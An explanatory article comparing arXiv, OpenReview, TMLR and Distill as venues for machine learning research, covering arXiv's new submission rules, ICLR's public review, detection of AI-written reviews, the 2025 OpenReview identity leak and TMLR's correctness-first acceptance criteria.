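# arXiv, OpenReview, TMLR and Distill: four ways to publish machine learning research

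## What arXiv does and what it leaves undone

arXiv (pronounced "archive") is a free online repository of scientific papers, which opened in 1991 and serves chiefly physics, mathematics and computer science. Researchers post papers there before, or without, peer review, which is the assessment of a paper by other researchers in the field, on which a journal or conference bases its decision. A paper made public in this way is a preprint. arXiv's running count, *Monthly Submissions*, had reached 2,980,812 by 12 March 2026. Cornell University housed the repository for 25 years, until it became an independent nonprofit on 1 July 2026.

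Most machine learning research now appears on arXiv first, and other researchers often read, cite and build on it before peer review. Three ventures have tried to add what arXiv lacks. OpenReview is a platform that makes peer review public. TMLR (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*) is a journal that judges whether the evidence supports a paper's claims rather than how important they are. Distill was a journal of interactive articles that stopped taking submissions in 2021.

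### The four jobs of publishing

Publishing research involves four jobs that are easy to confuse. *Distribution* is making a paper public, dated and findable. *Checking* is judging whether its evidence supports its claims. *Selection* is judging which papers deserve more attention. *Presentation* is explaining a result in a form such as a PDF or an interactive web page.

A traditional journal does all four jobs together. Reviewers look for errors, an editor decides whether the result matters enough, a typesetter lays out the paper, and the journal distributes it in print or online. This is convenient for readers who trust the journal, since they can leave these jobs to it. But nobody outside can read the paper until the reviewers have finished, and the journal can hold back a correct result because the editor considers it unimportant. Readers cannot tell whether a paper was rejected for error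 or for lack of importance, because journals announce only what they accept.

arXiv does mainly distribution. It charges neither authors nor readers, it leaves presentation to the authors (who mostly upload a file in LaTeX, the standard typesetting language of the mathematical sciences), and it leaves checking to whoever cares to do it. How far it also selects is a harder question, and the rules it has brought in since late 2025 have made it harder still.

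### From account to announcement

arXiv accepts papers only from registered authors and normally expects them to submit their own work. Someone new to a subject area may also need an endorsement from an established arXiv author. Until 21 January 2026, a university email address was enough to meet this requirement, so most academics hardly noticed it. First-time submitters now need an endorsement from an established author in their own field, while people who have already posted in the same section do not (Jones, 2026). Researchers whose earlier work was submitted by a colleague may qualify another way. In mathematics, for instance, arXiv automatically endorses people who have an institutional address and have claimed a paper that a co-author submitted, according to its help page *Math Endorsement*. Ralph Wijers, the astronomer who chairs arXiv's editorial council, told Jones that the aim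 was mostly to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from submitting rubbish, much of it AI-generated.

Many arXiv authors can become endorsers. They typically need between two and five papers that arXiv made public between three months and five years ago, according to *How do I become an endorser?*. arXiv asks endorsers to know the person or see the paper, and to refuse anyone unfamiliar with the basic facts of the field. It does not ask them to read the paper closely or verify it, so an endorsement is better evidence about the author than about the work. Some endorsers have added their own checks. The computer scientist Monperrus, who says generative AI has brought him more requests, puts strangers through three, beginning with a verified LinkedIn profile. The system makes it harder for outsiders with sound work but no academic contacts to submit papers.

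The author next uploads the files, grants arXiv an irrevocable licence to distribute them, and submits. Moderators, who are volunteers with the highest degree in their field, then screen the submission for topic, form and minimum scholarly standard. They can move a paper to a better-fitting category, or decline it because it is badly prepared, plagiarized or outside arXiv's subjects, or because it lacks "originality, novelty, significance". They give no feedback. Authors may appeal, but the decision on the appeal is final.

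A reader can therefore infer little from a paper's presence on arXiv. The paper passed a screening for topic and form, and it looked like research that other researchers could sensibly assess, which *Submission Guidelines*, arXiv's instructions to authors, calls "refereeable". Moderators do not rerun the code, work through the proof or check whether the experiments made fair comparisons. A reader can infer even less from a paper's absence, since arXiv may decline papers that a journal has already accepted. The wording about novelty and significance gives moderators some power to select papers, but they use it to set a minimum standard. Every paper that meets the standard gets the same kind of listing, however important its result.

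A paper that arrives by 14:00 US Eastern time usually goes public at 20:00 the same day. arXiv announces papers from Sunday to Thursday, and moderation can delay them. *Availability of submissions* explains that arXiv assigns a paper's permanent identifier only at announcement and never back-dates it, so if moderators hold a paper past the end of a month, its identifier shows the later month. The date stamp still records when the author submitted the paper, which is the date that matters in a dispute over who came first.

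Authors can correct a posted paper by uploading a replacement, and arXiv asks them not to submit corrections as new papers. After the fifth version, they can replace it at most once a week. Once arXiv has announced a paper, it treats the paper as part of the permanent record and considers removing it only if the submitter had no legal right to license it. arXiv can also mark a paper as withdrawn or add a note of concern, but ordinary scientific mistakes get corrected only if the authors choose to correct them.

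### Why machine learning leans on arXiv

In most sciences the prestigious venues are journals, which take papers all year, but in machine learning they are annual conferences, above all NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. An author who misses a deadline must wait for the next one and then for some months of review, by which time a model can be out of date. Posting on arXiv avoids this delay. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, researchers use it to spread findings fast, establish precedence and follow trends long before formal publication. arXiv distributes papers but leaves checking and selecting them to the conferences.

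Posting preprints on arXiv does not fit perfectly with peer review. Some preprints become famous and influence other researchers before reviewers reject them. Preprints can also undermine the double-blind review used by the big conferences, in which authors and reviewers do not know each other's names, so that reviewers judge the work rather than the authors' reputations. A preprint has its authors' names on the first page, and a reviewer who searches for the title will find them. The conferences allow preprints anyway, and few researchers would accept a ban.

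### The flood and the new rules

Moderation works only as long as volunteers can look at every submission. arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016 and 20,569 in September 2024, growth of roughly 10% a year. Over the next two years growth rose to roughly 40% a year, and arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026. These figures come from arXiv's Kat Boboris (2026, in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*). Boboris also reports that the September 2026 papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, about one for every four or five submissions. Between September 2024 and September 2026, submissions to cs.AI, the artificial intelligence category within computer science, rose more than sixfold, while the other categories roughly doubled.

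arXiv's first response concerned two kinds of paper that report no new results. Review articles, or surveys, summarize the existing research on a topic; position papers argue for an opinion. On 31 October 2025 arXiv announced, in *Attention Authors*, that in computer science both must now pass peer review at a journal or conference before their authors submit them. Authors have to document this, and without the documents arXiv will probably reject the paper. It was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, many of them "little more than annotated bibliographies", in a phrase that 404 Media quoted from the announcement. Language models had made such papers very easy to produce.

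arXiv's position is that this enforces existing practice. Review articles and position papers were never among its official content types, as The Decoder points out, and moderators had let some in at their own discretion. Ordinary research papers are unaffected. As an account of the written rules this seems right. What authors relied on, however, was the discretion, and that has mostly gone. A computer scientist who could once post a survey and hear from readers the following week must now wait for a venue to accept it, so that in the strict sense a computer science survey on arXiv is no longer a preprint at all. Other distributors have noticed the gap. The Stanford Digital Repository promptly invited the university's authors to deposit these papers there and receive a DOI, a permanent identifier for citation.

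In May 2026 arXiv added a one-year suspension for authors who submit unchecked output from a language model. The suspension requires "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", according to arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson (quoted in CERN Courier, 2026). Citations to nonexistent papers would count, as would a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers. arXiv presumably chose these signs because moderators can spot them without assessing the science. *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that research-integrity specialists welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale.

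The broadest rule, in force since 1 October 2026, limits each submitter to two new submissions per calendar month, in any category. Submitters may also have at most three active submissions at once, a limit that dates from 2024 according to 闻乐 (2026), a reporter for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. A paper that moderators reject counts towards the monthly limit because it has already taken their time, but replacements and papers that the author pulls before announcement do not. A paper counts only against the person who submits it, so a researcher can be a co-author on any number of other papers that month.

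### Is arXiv turning into a journal?

Boboris presents the cap as a temporary measure. She argues that before AI, there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, and moderators only had to restrain the few people far above it. That limit has gone, and arXiv wants time to improve its tools and work out good practice for authors who use AI, which it permits if they disclose it. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, made a fairness argument in a statement reported by Gault (2026). He said that a fairly small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time, so good papers can wait days or weeks. arXiv also complains of "thin papers of narrow scope" and of "salami papers", in which authors slice one study into several articles. Moderators at SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences,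 were also under strain, so it turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025, according to its director, Cohen (2026).

The sharpest criticism came from the biologist Avasthi (2026), in a post that she disclosed drafting with the help of an AI model. She argues that advocates of open science are accidentally building journals by turning to gatekeeping whenever AI makes them nervous. In her view, arXiv has reimposed the old limit on writing speed and set it according to its volunteers' hours, so those hours now determine how much science enters the record. She also objects that the cap applies to everyone, although by Dietterich's own account a small share of authors cause the trouble. Her examples of those it will affect are a lab with three papers ready after two years of work and a student posting the chapters of a thesis. Because a rejected paper still counts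 toward the cap, she expects cautious authors to hold back anything unusual.

This goes too far as a claim about the total number of papers. A limit of two a month still allows each submitter 24 papers a year, so a lab of five could post 120. arXiv also received 42,152 submissions in October 2026, its highest monthly figure yet, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). If arXiv hoped the cap would slow submissions, this figure suggests it hasn't, but one month is thin evidence, and the total doesn't show whether moderators' time is now shared more fairly.

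The cap is also easy to get around. The astrophysicist who blogs as telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns submitting, and Avasthi points out that paper mills, businesses that produce papers for sale, can do the same. Against mills, January's endorsement rule probably matters more than the cap, because a mill that wants extra submitters now has to find established authors to vouch for them. How well this works depends on how careful the endorsers are.

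Avasthi's charge about journals is harder to dismiss. arXiv now requires other venues' peer review for whole classes of paper, counts narrowness as a fault, and asks in its guidance on the cap for work that is "complete, polished, and ready to be shared". These are judgements about which papers deserve to appear, and preprint servers used to leave most such judgements to authors. Avasthi wants arXiv to build better software instead. Papers that link their claims to raw data, code and version histories would move quickly, and software would test whether the statistics can be recomputed from the data. This might well work better than limiting submissions, but arXiv would then begin to check results, which is a larger departure from its original role than any limit on numbers.

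### A test case

Suppose a doctoral student carefully tests a published interpretability method, a technique for working out what a neural network is computing internally, on several models that its inventors did not use. The student finds that the method does not generalize.

arXiv would very probably post this paper within days. A student new to the site would need an endorsement, most likely from a supervisor, and the paper would take one of the two places for that month. There is some risk that a moderator weary of thin papers would find a negative result about a single method too narrow, but it is original research with experiments, and the 2025 rule does not touch it. From then on anyone could read it, cite it and see when the student submitted it. Nobody would have checked whether the student implemented the method correctly, which is the first thing its inventors would want to dispute.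 The paper would also have plenty of company, since October's total works out at some 1,900 submissions per weekday across all subjects, and arXiv would attach no warning to the original paper.

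## Public peer review on OpenReview

OpenReview is a website where conferences and journals run peer review. Authors upload papers, organizers assign reviewers, and reviewers post their reports. Each venue decides who can see what and when, so the process isn't always public, despite the site's name. For example, NeurIPS keeps submissions confidential during review, under its *main track handbook 2026*, while the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) makes almost everything public. People who praise or criticize OpenReview for its openness are often talking about ICLR's policy.

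Andrew McCallum, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, started OpenReview, and ICLR used it for its first meeting in 2013. It is a nonprofit, and most large AI conferences now depend on it. In 2025 it handled over 278,000 submissions for more than 1,300 conferences and workshops, according to a fundraising letter from Pineau, Precup and colleagues, who together pledged $1 million to OpenReview. They add that this exceeds arXiv's yearly volume, although OpenReview has less than a third of arXiv's staff. The comparison slightly overstates OpenReview's volume, because a paper that one conference rejects is often submitted to the next and counted again.

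### Four meanings of "open"

A venue can decide separately whether to make its papers public, publish the reviews, name the reviewers, and let anyone comment. The three main venues in this comparison combine these choices differently.

| Venue | Papers public | Reviews public | Reviewers' names public | Outsiders can comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | All, even after rejection | All | No | Yes, under their own names |
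| NeurIPS | After the decision, mostly accepted papers | For the same papers | No | Not during review |
| TMLR | Yes, from the start of review | Yes | No | Yes |

None of these venues names its reviewers. A junior researcher who publicly criticizes a powerful one might face retaliation, and most venues prefer frank reviews to signed ones.

Research on public reviews relies heavily on ICLR. NeurIPS and ICML let authors make the pages of their rejected papers public, but *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) points out that few do. A study of those conferences therefore includes mostly accepted papers.

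### A paper's path through ICLR

The deadline for ICLR 2027 was 25 September 2026. OpenReview posts each paper without its authors' names and provides an anonymous citation entry so that other researchers can cite the paper during review.

A paper typically gets three or four reviews, which ICLR publishes without the reviewers' names. In its call for papers, ICLR scheduled the reviews for 5 November, followed by two weeks of public discussion. Authors reply to the reviews and can upload revised versions, which the system compares with the original. Reviewers may ignore a revision that differs too much from the version they first read. Anyone with an account can join the discussion, but outsiders must sign their comments. The reviewers then discuss the paper privately with the area chair, a researcher who oversees a group of papers and recommends decisions. ICLR plans to announce its decisions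 on 16 December.

After that, ICLR attaches the authors' names to every submission, including rejected ones. ICLR does not delete papers, so one withdrawn after the deadline stays in a public section for withdrawn work, and its authors' names appear immediately.

OpenReview has therefore become an archive as well. ICLR 2026 accepted 5,355 papers and rejected 8,408, and authors withdrew another 5,042, according to ICLR's retrospective. So the archive holds far more rejected and withdrawn papers than accepted ones, and it keeps the objections next to each reviewed paper. An arXiv copy of a rejected paper normally doesn't show that it was rejected. Authors can post a corrected version on arXiv years later, while an ICLR submission stays as it was when the process ended.

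Posting a paper on arXiv can also undermine anonymous review on OpenReview. ICLR lets authors post a nearly identical copy on arXiv under their names, as long as the submission doesn't explicitly refer to it, so their anonymity depends on reviewers not looking for that copy.

### Does a public record deter weak papers?

Supporters of open review expect reviewers to take more care if anyone can read their reports. They also argue that readers can see whether a paper was rejected because of an error or because reviewers found it unimportant, and that authors will hesitate to submit half-finished work if a rejection will stay attached to their names. ICLR's organizers openly rely on this last argument. They write in their post on the 2027 rules that people who ask for a reviewer's time should be willing to stand behind the paper whatever the outcome, and they warn first-time authors in the call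 for papers that rejected work stays public.

The evidence that naming rejected authors deters submissions is weak. ICLR has named them since its experiment with open review began, yet submissions rose from 490 in 2017 to 3,422 in 2022, according to Paper Copilot's *ICLR statistics*, and from 11,603 in 2025 to 19,525 in 2026, according to ICLR's fact sheet. *一份“慢科研”倡议和一群慢不下来的本科生* (侯, 2026), an article in China Science Daily, reports that submission numbers on OpenReview for ICLR 2027 passed 60,000 after the abstract deadline, more than all earlier years together. That increase is enormous, even though some of those abstracts will never have become full papers.

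Submissions might have risen even faster without the policy. ICML 2026, where most rejected papers stay private, involved over 24,000 papers, according to Dudík (2026) in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*. That is more than ICLR 2026 received, but ICML's deadline fell some months later in a period of very fast growth, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

侯's article suggests why the threat of embarrassment works so badly. Xiaoguang Han, a professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, interviewed an undergraduate who had submitted a first-author paper to ICLR. The student could not clearly explain what problem the paper addressed or what was new in it. A doctoral student had supplied the idea, and the work had taken two months. Another student applied for graduate places with one accepted paper and two under submission. If a pending submission already helps an application,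 a rejection some months later does little harm, especially to someone with no reputation yet. The policy probably restrains established researchers more, and they were less likely to submit unfinished work anyway.

Authors respond to bad reviews by withdrawing their papers, but by then volunteers have already spent time reviewing them. According to Paper Copilot, withdrawals rose from 6% of ICLR submissions in 2018 to 26% in 2026. The papers withdrawn in 2026 had an average score of 3.36, against 5.39 for accepted ones.

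### Who writes the reviews?

Publishing reviews does not seem to have stopped some reviewers from handing the job to a language model, but it lets outsiders estimate how often this happens. In November 2025 Bradley Emi of Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI text, downloaded some 19,000 papers and 70,000 reviews from ICLR 2026. In *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, Emi (2025) counted 15,899 reviews as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. As a control, Emi ran the same detector on ICLR's 2022 reviews, and it labelled none of them fully AI-generated. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) used a different classifier and found that the share of AI-generated reviews rose each year from 2022 to 2025.

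Emi's control shows that the detector rarely mistakes unaided human writing for a model's. It can't show how the detector classifies reviews in which a person formed the opinion and a model wrote it up, because there were hardly any such reviews in 2022. This matters because ICLR permitted help with the writing.

*Sem-Detect* (Duarte, Tufts and colleagues, 2026) introduces a detector for AI-generated peer reviews. It breaks a suspect review into separate claims and measures how closely they match the claims in several language models' reviews of the same paper. Different models tend to raise the same points about a paper, while people raise more unusual ones, so a review full of the models' points probably came from a model, however it is worded. In tests, the method misclassified fewer than 3.5% of human reviews that a model had polished. On reviews of about 600 papers from ICLR 2026, Pangram's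 detector classified 24% as fully AI-generated, while Sem-Detect classified 5% that way.

So most of the reviews that Pangram flags may contain a person's judgement, written up by a model. But Sem-Detect could classify a review as partly human even if the reviewer gave a model only two or three notes and let it invent the rest. The share of reviews in which most of the assessment came from a model is probably between 5% and 21%.

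*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) tests Pangram's labels in another way. The researchers searched all 159,775 author comments on ICLR 2026 papers and found 58 cases in which authors accused a particular review of being AI-generated. Pangram had labelled 50 of the 58 as fully AI-generated and two as fully human. The paper treats this as independent validation, which seems too strong because Emi had put every label online on 18 November, in the middle of the discussion period. Some authors may have checked the labels before complaining.

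Emi also found that reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores, and concluded that reviewers were using AI to reach their verdicts as well as to word them. Another possible explanation is that lenient or hurried reviewers are more likely to use AI. The experiment at ICML 2026 avoided this problem by randomly assigning some reviewers to a complete ban on language models and others to a policy that allowed limited help. Dudík reports that scores, reviewers' confidence and final decisions barely differed between the two groups. But in an anonymous survey with 1,486 responses, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted using a model, and 36.5% of the others admitted a use that their policy forbade. The experiment therefore measures the effect of announcing a rule more than the effect of AI.

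ICLR chose to judge reviews by their quality. It ran two AI detectors on every review and told area chairs which reviews both detectors had flagged as entirely AI-generated. The area chairs then decided whether those reviews were poor. ICLR removes reviewers from its pool if they repeatedly write poor reviews. It also used software to search papers for references to publications that don't exist. Because the software produced many false positives, at least three people looked at a flagged paper before ICLR rejected it.

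A ban on AI reviews may come to look misguided. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) found that AI reviews of articles were better than reviews by well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. They note that the AAAI-26 conference added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. The label told authors which review came from an AI. A reviewer who passes off a model's opinion as their own hides its source from the area chair, even if the opinion is good.

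These studies don't establish whether publishing reviews improves them, because none compares public reviews with private ones. Publication did let researchers measure the problem quickly, whereas ICML had to ask its reviewers to admit to it. ICLR thanked the researchers who ran these large analyses and credited its policy with exposing problems "only visible at scale".

### The leak of November 2025

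On 27 November 2025 ICLR's organizers learned that a flaw in OpenReview's API was exposing the hidden names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. OpenReview fixed it within about an hour. By then someone had collected the details of over ten thousand ICLR submissions, 45% of the total according to ICLR, and the dataset was circulating online. The next morning the organizers found that one account had posted reviewers' identities in public comments on 600 papers.

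Some authors and reviewers tried to collude. Outsiders harassed and intimidated reviewers and offered them bribes. ICLR also heard that people might have exploited the flaw since 11 November, so any score change during the discussion was suspect.

Starting again with new reviewers would have overwhelmed the field, so ICLR froze the discussion, restored all reviews and scores to what they were before the discussion began, and gave every paper a new area chair. The new chairs read the earlier exchanges and estimated where they would have led. Authors who had honestly persuaded a reviewer lost the higher score and had to hope the new chair would notice. ICLR banned the person who had spread the names and rejected the papers of members who tried to collude. It later reported that acceptances followed reviewers' opinions much as in earlier years. That is reassuring about the overall pattern, but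 it can't show that individual papers got the decision they would otherwise have had.

The leak was a failure of the software more than of ICLR's openness, since any system for double-blind review must store the names it hides. It also affected closed conferences. NeurIPS's *Reaffirming our Code of Conduct* threatened penalties for anyone who misused the names, as did ACL, the main association for research on language processing. But openness made the consequences worse at ICLR, where anyone could match a leaked name to a published review and the leaker could post in public comments. HotCRP, a competing system, has had flaws too. Its *Security notice 202601* (2026) reports that in January 2026 an attacker downloaded about 500 confidential submissions to a computer security conference. The attacker did not get reviewers' names, and at ICLR the papers would already have been public.

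The leak also showed how much of the field depends on one small organization. In December the NeurIPS Foundation gave OpenReview $500,000 for staff and security, according to NeurIPS's *Supporting Our Community’s Infrastructure* (2025). ICML doubled its donation and paid for security audits and rewards for people who report flaws, according to its post *To Our Reviewers* (2025).

### Reviewers who were someone else

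OpenReview's staff had already found a different weakness in how the site handles identity. *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review* (Shah, Bok and colleagues, 2025) describes 94 fake reviewer profiles that the staff uncovered in investigations in 2024 and 2025. Dishonest researchers signed up under the names of real, qualified people, tried to get their own papers assigned to these false identities, and then wrote themselves favourable reviews. Checking email addresses didn't stop them, because all 94 profiles had a confirmed address. Of these addresses, 92 were at reputable universities, many of which let members create extra addresses under other names.

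Shah and colleagues recommend linking reviewers to papers they can be shown to have published, checking profiles created just before a deadline more closely, and having established researchers vouch for newcomers, as arXiv does. They say OpenReview has already adopted several of their recommendations. Signed reviews would also help, since people could notice reviews under their names that they never wrote, but conferences understandably don't want them after the harassment of November 2025.

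### Limiting submissions

Between ICLR 2025 and ICLR 2026, submissions grew by 68% and the number of reviewers by 18%. For 2027, the organizers limited each author to 20 papers, only one of which may have no qualified reviewer among its authors. A qualified reviewer is someone who has published at one of the major venues on ICLR's list. If authors exceed a limit, ICLR rejects their papers at random until they comply. Unlike under arXiv's monthly cap, a paper counts toward the limits of every co-author.

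The organizers based the one-paper rule on the previous year's data. About 20% of ICLR 2026 submissions had no qualified reviewer among their authors, and about 40% of those had authors with several such papers. ICLR rejected a quarter of the group without full review and accepted the rest at about half the usual rate. The organizers stress that many of these papers were still excellent.

The 20-paper limit has much less effect. Fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded it in 2026, and nobody had more than 20 papers accepted. ICLR's organizers find it hard to imagine contributing meaningfully to 20 papers. They kept the number high because junior researchers often can't control which papers their supervisor joins, and could have lost their submissions at short notice under a stricter limit.

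They concede that the one-paper rule can also apply to experienced researchers from neighbouring fields whose publications aren't on the list, and to junior authors with several good papers that earlier reviewers treated badly. They also concede that the rule makes a qualified reviewer's name valuable, so some reviewers may sell or give away the use of their names as co-authors on work they didn't do. ICLR asks people to report such offers.

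These drawbacks seem reasonable, but the limits are too loose to fix the shortage of reviewers. Even at three reviews each, 60,000 papers would need 180,000 reviews, and ICLR 2026 collected 76,139. Hiemstra (2026), a critic of using AI for reviewing, suggests that conferences might stop taking submissions and invite speakers instead. That would solve the shortage, but whoever writes the invitations would decide who speaks.

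### The negative result at ICLR

The student who found that an interpretability method doesn't generalize would now have to wait for the deadline in autumn 2027. If the supervisor has published at a major venue, the one-paper limit won't apply, but one author must review at least three other papers. A student working alone without such a publication would use up their only submission for the year.

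The review could be worth the wait. The method's inventors could explain, under their own names, what they think the student implemented wrongly, and the student could run the missing experiment and upload a revision within the two weeks. arXiv doesn't host this kind of exchange. But conferences match papers to reviewers with the right expertise, so the unnamed reviewers might include the inventors, who would have an interest in the outcome.

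ICLR asks reviewers to judge significance as well as correctness, and it accepted only 27% of submissions in 2026. If a student submitted a paper showing that one method fails, reviewers could easily agree that the experiments are sound and still find the result too minor for the conference. The paper would then stay on OpenReview under the student's name, marked as rejected, and people would have to read the reviews to learn that nobody had found a mistake in it.

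## TMLR and the separation of correctness from importance

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) exists partly for papers that reviewers find sound but minor, and its stated policy is to emphasize "technical correctness over subjective significance". It is a free online journal, a sister to the older *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR), and it runs its reviews on OpenReview. It accepts conference-length papers nearly all year round. Its founding editors, Hadsell, Cho and Larochelle, opened it in March 2022 with about 150 action editors and 1,500 reviewers (*TMLR is now accepting submissions*, 2022).

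### Two questions

An action editor, whose role is similar to that of a conference's area chair, decides on each paper by answering two questions. The first is "Are the claims made in the submission supported by accurate and convincing evidence?" The second is whether "some individuals in TMLR's audience" would find the results interesting, and whether the paper explains them clearly enough for its intended readers. TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria* gives the first question more weight.

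Authors can fix a gap between claims and evidence by adding evidence or narrowing the claims. Suppose they test a method on two small models and claim that it works for language models in general. They can test it on larger models, or they can limit the claim to the models they tested. Conference reviewers often ask for more experiments, but at TMLR narrowing the claim is equally acceptable.

The second question requires only a few interested readers, and reviewers who are unsure should assume that the paper has them. TMLR deliberately left the words "significant", "impactful" and "novel" out of its criteria. Reviewers may not reject a paper because it fails to set a benchmark record or because it studies an existing method. They may reject a paper for falsely claiming to be new, as they may for any other false claim.

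TMLR illustrates its bar for interest with two papers that repeat someone else's experiments. The first is a class report that reruns a published paper's experiments. The student who wrote it learned something, but reviewers can reject it for lack of interest if it has no lesson that carries over to other work. The second systematically studies how robust or general a published method is and draws lessons that researchers can act on, so it could qualify.

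The student whose interpretability method failed on new models has a paper much closer to the second one. To be safe, the student should explain where the method breaks down and what users should check before trusting it. The claims also have to stay within the evidence. If the experiments covered four models, the paper can say that the method failed on those four, but a title saying that it doesn't work would invite an objection. In July 2025 TMLR (2025) gave a special label for reproducibility studies to a paper by Wiegman and colleagues, who had re-examined an interpretability paper on how language models handle facts and counterfactuals. TMLR might reject a second student's paper with the same negative result, because it turns away papers that merely re-implement an idea that others have already reproduced.

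### From submission to decision

Authors upload an anonymous paper and recommend an action editor. Once TMLR has assigned an editor, that editor has a week to check for reasons to reject the paper immediately, such as a topic outside the journal's scope. Only papers that pass this check become public, and they do so before any reviews are written. The editor sends each of these papers to at least three reviewers, who can include volunteers from the public if the editor agrees.

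Reviewers get two weeks for a paper of up to 12 pages and four weeks for a longer one. The authors see each review as it arrives, but the public and the other reviewers see none until all three are in, which keeps the reviews independent. Reviewers give no score or recommendation at this stage, so that they can keep an open mind. Authors then have at least two weeks to reply and upload as many revisions as they need. Reviewers submit their recommendations between two and four weeks after the third review, and TMLR asks the editor to decide within a week of receiving them. The editor can accept the paper, accept it with minor revisions, or reject it.

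TMLR keeps rejected papers on OpenReview, as ICLR does, but without the authors' names unless they choose to add them. Authors who add their names can't submit a revised version to TMLR. Because authors can stay anonymous after a rejection, TMLR gives up the threat of embarrassment that ICLR relies on to discourage submissions, but judging by ICLR's submission figures, that threat seems to have little effect.

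TMLR's *Frequently Asked Questions* leaves it to reviewers whether to look at the appendix or the supplementary material, where authors usually put their code. A reader can therefore infer from acceptance that an editor, advised by three reviewers, found that the evidence in the paper supported its claims, but not that anyone reran the experiments. If someone finds an error later, the editors-in-chief can retract the paper, even for an honest mistake, whereas arXiv mostly leaves authors to deal with such mistakes.

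TMLR lets authors post the same paper on arXiv under their own names, but its *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* forbid reviewers to search for it. Reviewers who come across it by accident and think it will influence them should tell the action editor, who may replace them.

TMLR also accepts surveys if they draw new connections, highlight trends or suggest open problems. Acceptance should therefore meet arXiv's new requirement that computer science surveys be peer reviewed. A survey under review at TMLR is also already public on OpenReview, though without its authors' names, so arXiv's rule does less to delay its release. Position papers don't have this option, since TMLR doesn't list them among the kinds of work it publishes.

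### How selection comes back

TMLR's editors judge importance after acceptance, when they can add labels called certifications. A Featured Certification marks a paper that a leading conference would probably have chosen for a talk or a spotlight. The Outstanding Certification is the equivalent of a conference's best-paper award. All the editors-in-chief must approve it, and they can wait a year or more after publication, when they have some idea of what other researchers think of the work. Conferences choose their prizewinners before most people have read the papers, so being able to wait seems a clear improvement.

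TMLR rewards particular kinds of paper with its Reproducibility and Survey Certifications. In 2024 it published just over 900 papers and gave 22 Reproducibility Certifications and 28 Survey Certifications. The Expert Certification is odder, because TMLR gives it to papers whose authors are highly rated TMLR reviewers. It is a way to thank them for reviewing, not evidence about the paper.

TMLR's newest label, the Journal-to-Conference (J2C) Certification, has the most practical value. Machine learning researchers build careers and meet collaborators at conferences, and a journal paper alone gives them no reason to attend. ICLR had been inviting some TMLR authors to present since 2024, and in October 2025 TMLR joined a shared scheme with NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. The editor and reviewers say whether each paper would suit one of these conferences, and TMLR awards the certification on that basis.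 Authors with this certification, or a Featured or Outstanding one, can ask to present at one of the three.

Engelhardt, Larochelle and Murray set out the terms in *The NeurIPS/ICLR/ICML Journal-to-Conference Track*. A paper must have appeared in 2025 or later and can't extend an earlier conference paper. The conference doesn't review the paper again or include it in the proceedings, but its authors normally get a poster slot. Each of the three conferences had 150 places in 2026, which TMLR papers share with papers from JMLR, and organizers accept eligible requests until the places run out.

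So TMLR's reviewers still assess importance, but they record it separately from correctness. TMLR publishes a sound but dull paper without a label instead of rejecting it as it would a false one.

### Speed and acceptance rates

In 2024, the median conference-length paper at TMLR waited 97 days for a decision, compared with 126 at NeurIPS, according to the *2024 TMLR Annual Report* (Cho, Kamath and colleagues, 2024). Longer papers took 113 days. The advantage over NeurIPS is larger than 29 days because TMLR authors don't have to wait for an annual deadline before review begins.

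TMLR is still slower than intended. If every editor and reviewer met every deadline, a decision would take 60 to 70 days. In *How Long Do TMLR Decisions Actually Take?*, Robertson (2026) used OpenReview timestamps to measure the time from the third review to the decision for 4,865 papers. The median was 45.2 days, and 82.5% of papers took longer than the five-week maximum that TMLR's guidance implies, which has an exception for discussions still in progress. The true median is probably higher, since another 571 papers had their reviews but no decision yet.

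Robertson's post gives the total number of submissions as both 5,844 and 5,784. It also dates the data to February 2025 and the writing to February 2026. The 2025 date must be a mistake, because at the monthly rates in the annual report, TMLR had received only about 4,000 submissions by the end of 2024.

Robertson also found that the rejection rate rose only slightly with the wait, from 27% for the quickest decisions to just over 30% for the slowest, and concluded that the extra time was pure delay. That doesn't quite follow, because a long discussion could greatly improve a paper without changing the decision, and the timestamps can't show whether it did.

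Much of the trouble seems to lie with reviewers. Throughout 2024, action editors complained that they struggled to find reviewers who responded, although TMLR had enough reviewers on paper. Its 2,026 reviewers, at the default of six papers a year each, could have written about 12,000 reviews, while 150 submissions a month need about 5,400 a year. The number of reviewers fell slightly even though TMLR had invited every published paper's first author to join. TMLR also closes to new submissions for about a month each winter.

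TMLR accepted 69% of the papers that went through review in 2024, or 51% counting desk rejections and withdrawals. NeurIPS accepted 24.52% of its 21,575 main-track submissions the following year, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). TMLR lets authors narrow a paper's claims to get it accepted and doesn't reject sound work for being minor, so it would accept more papers than NeurIPS even if its reviewers were just as strict about evidence. But its higher acceptance rate makes publication in TMLR less useful to a busy reader deciding what to read.

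### Papers written by AI

TMLR allows authors to use language models as tools but not to list them as authors, and it holds the human authors responsible for everything in the paper. Cho and colleagues explain that the editors wrote this policy after a handful of suspicious cases, none of which they could confirm. TMLR sets stricter rules in its FAQ, where it expects the ideas and results to come from people and requires a footnote on the first page if the authors used a model to help write the paper.

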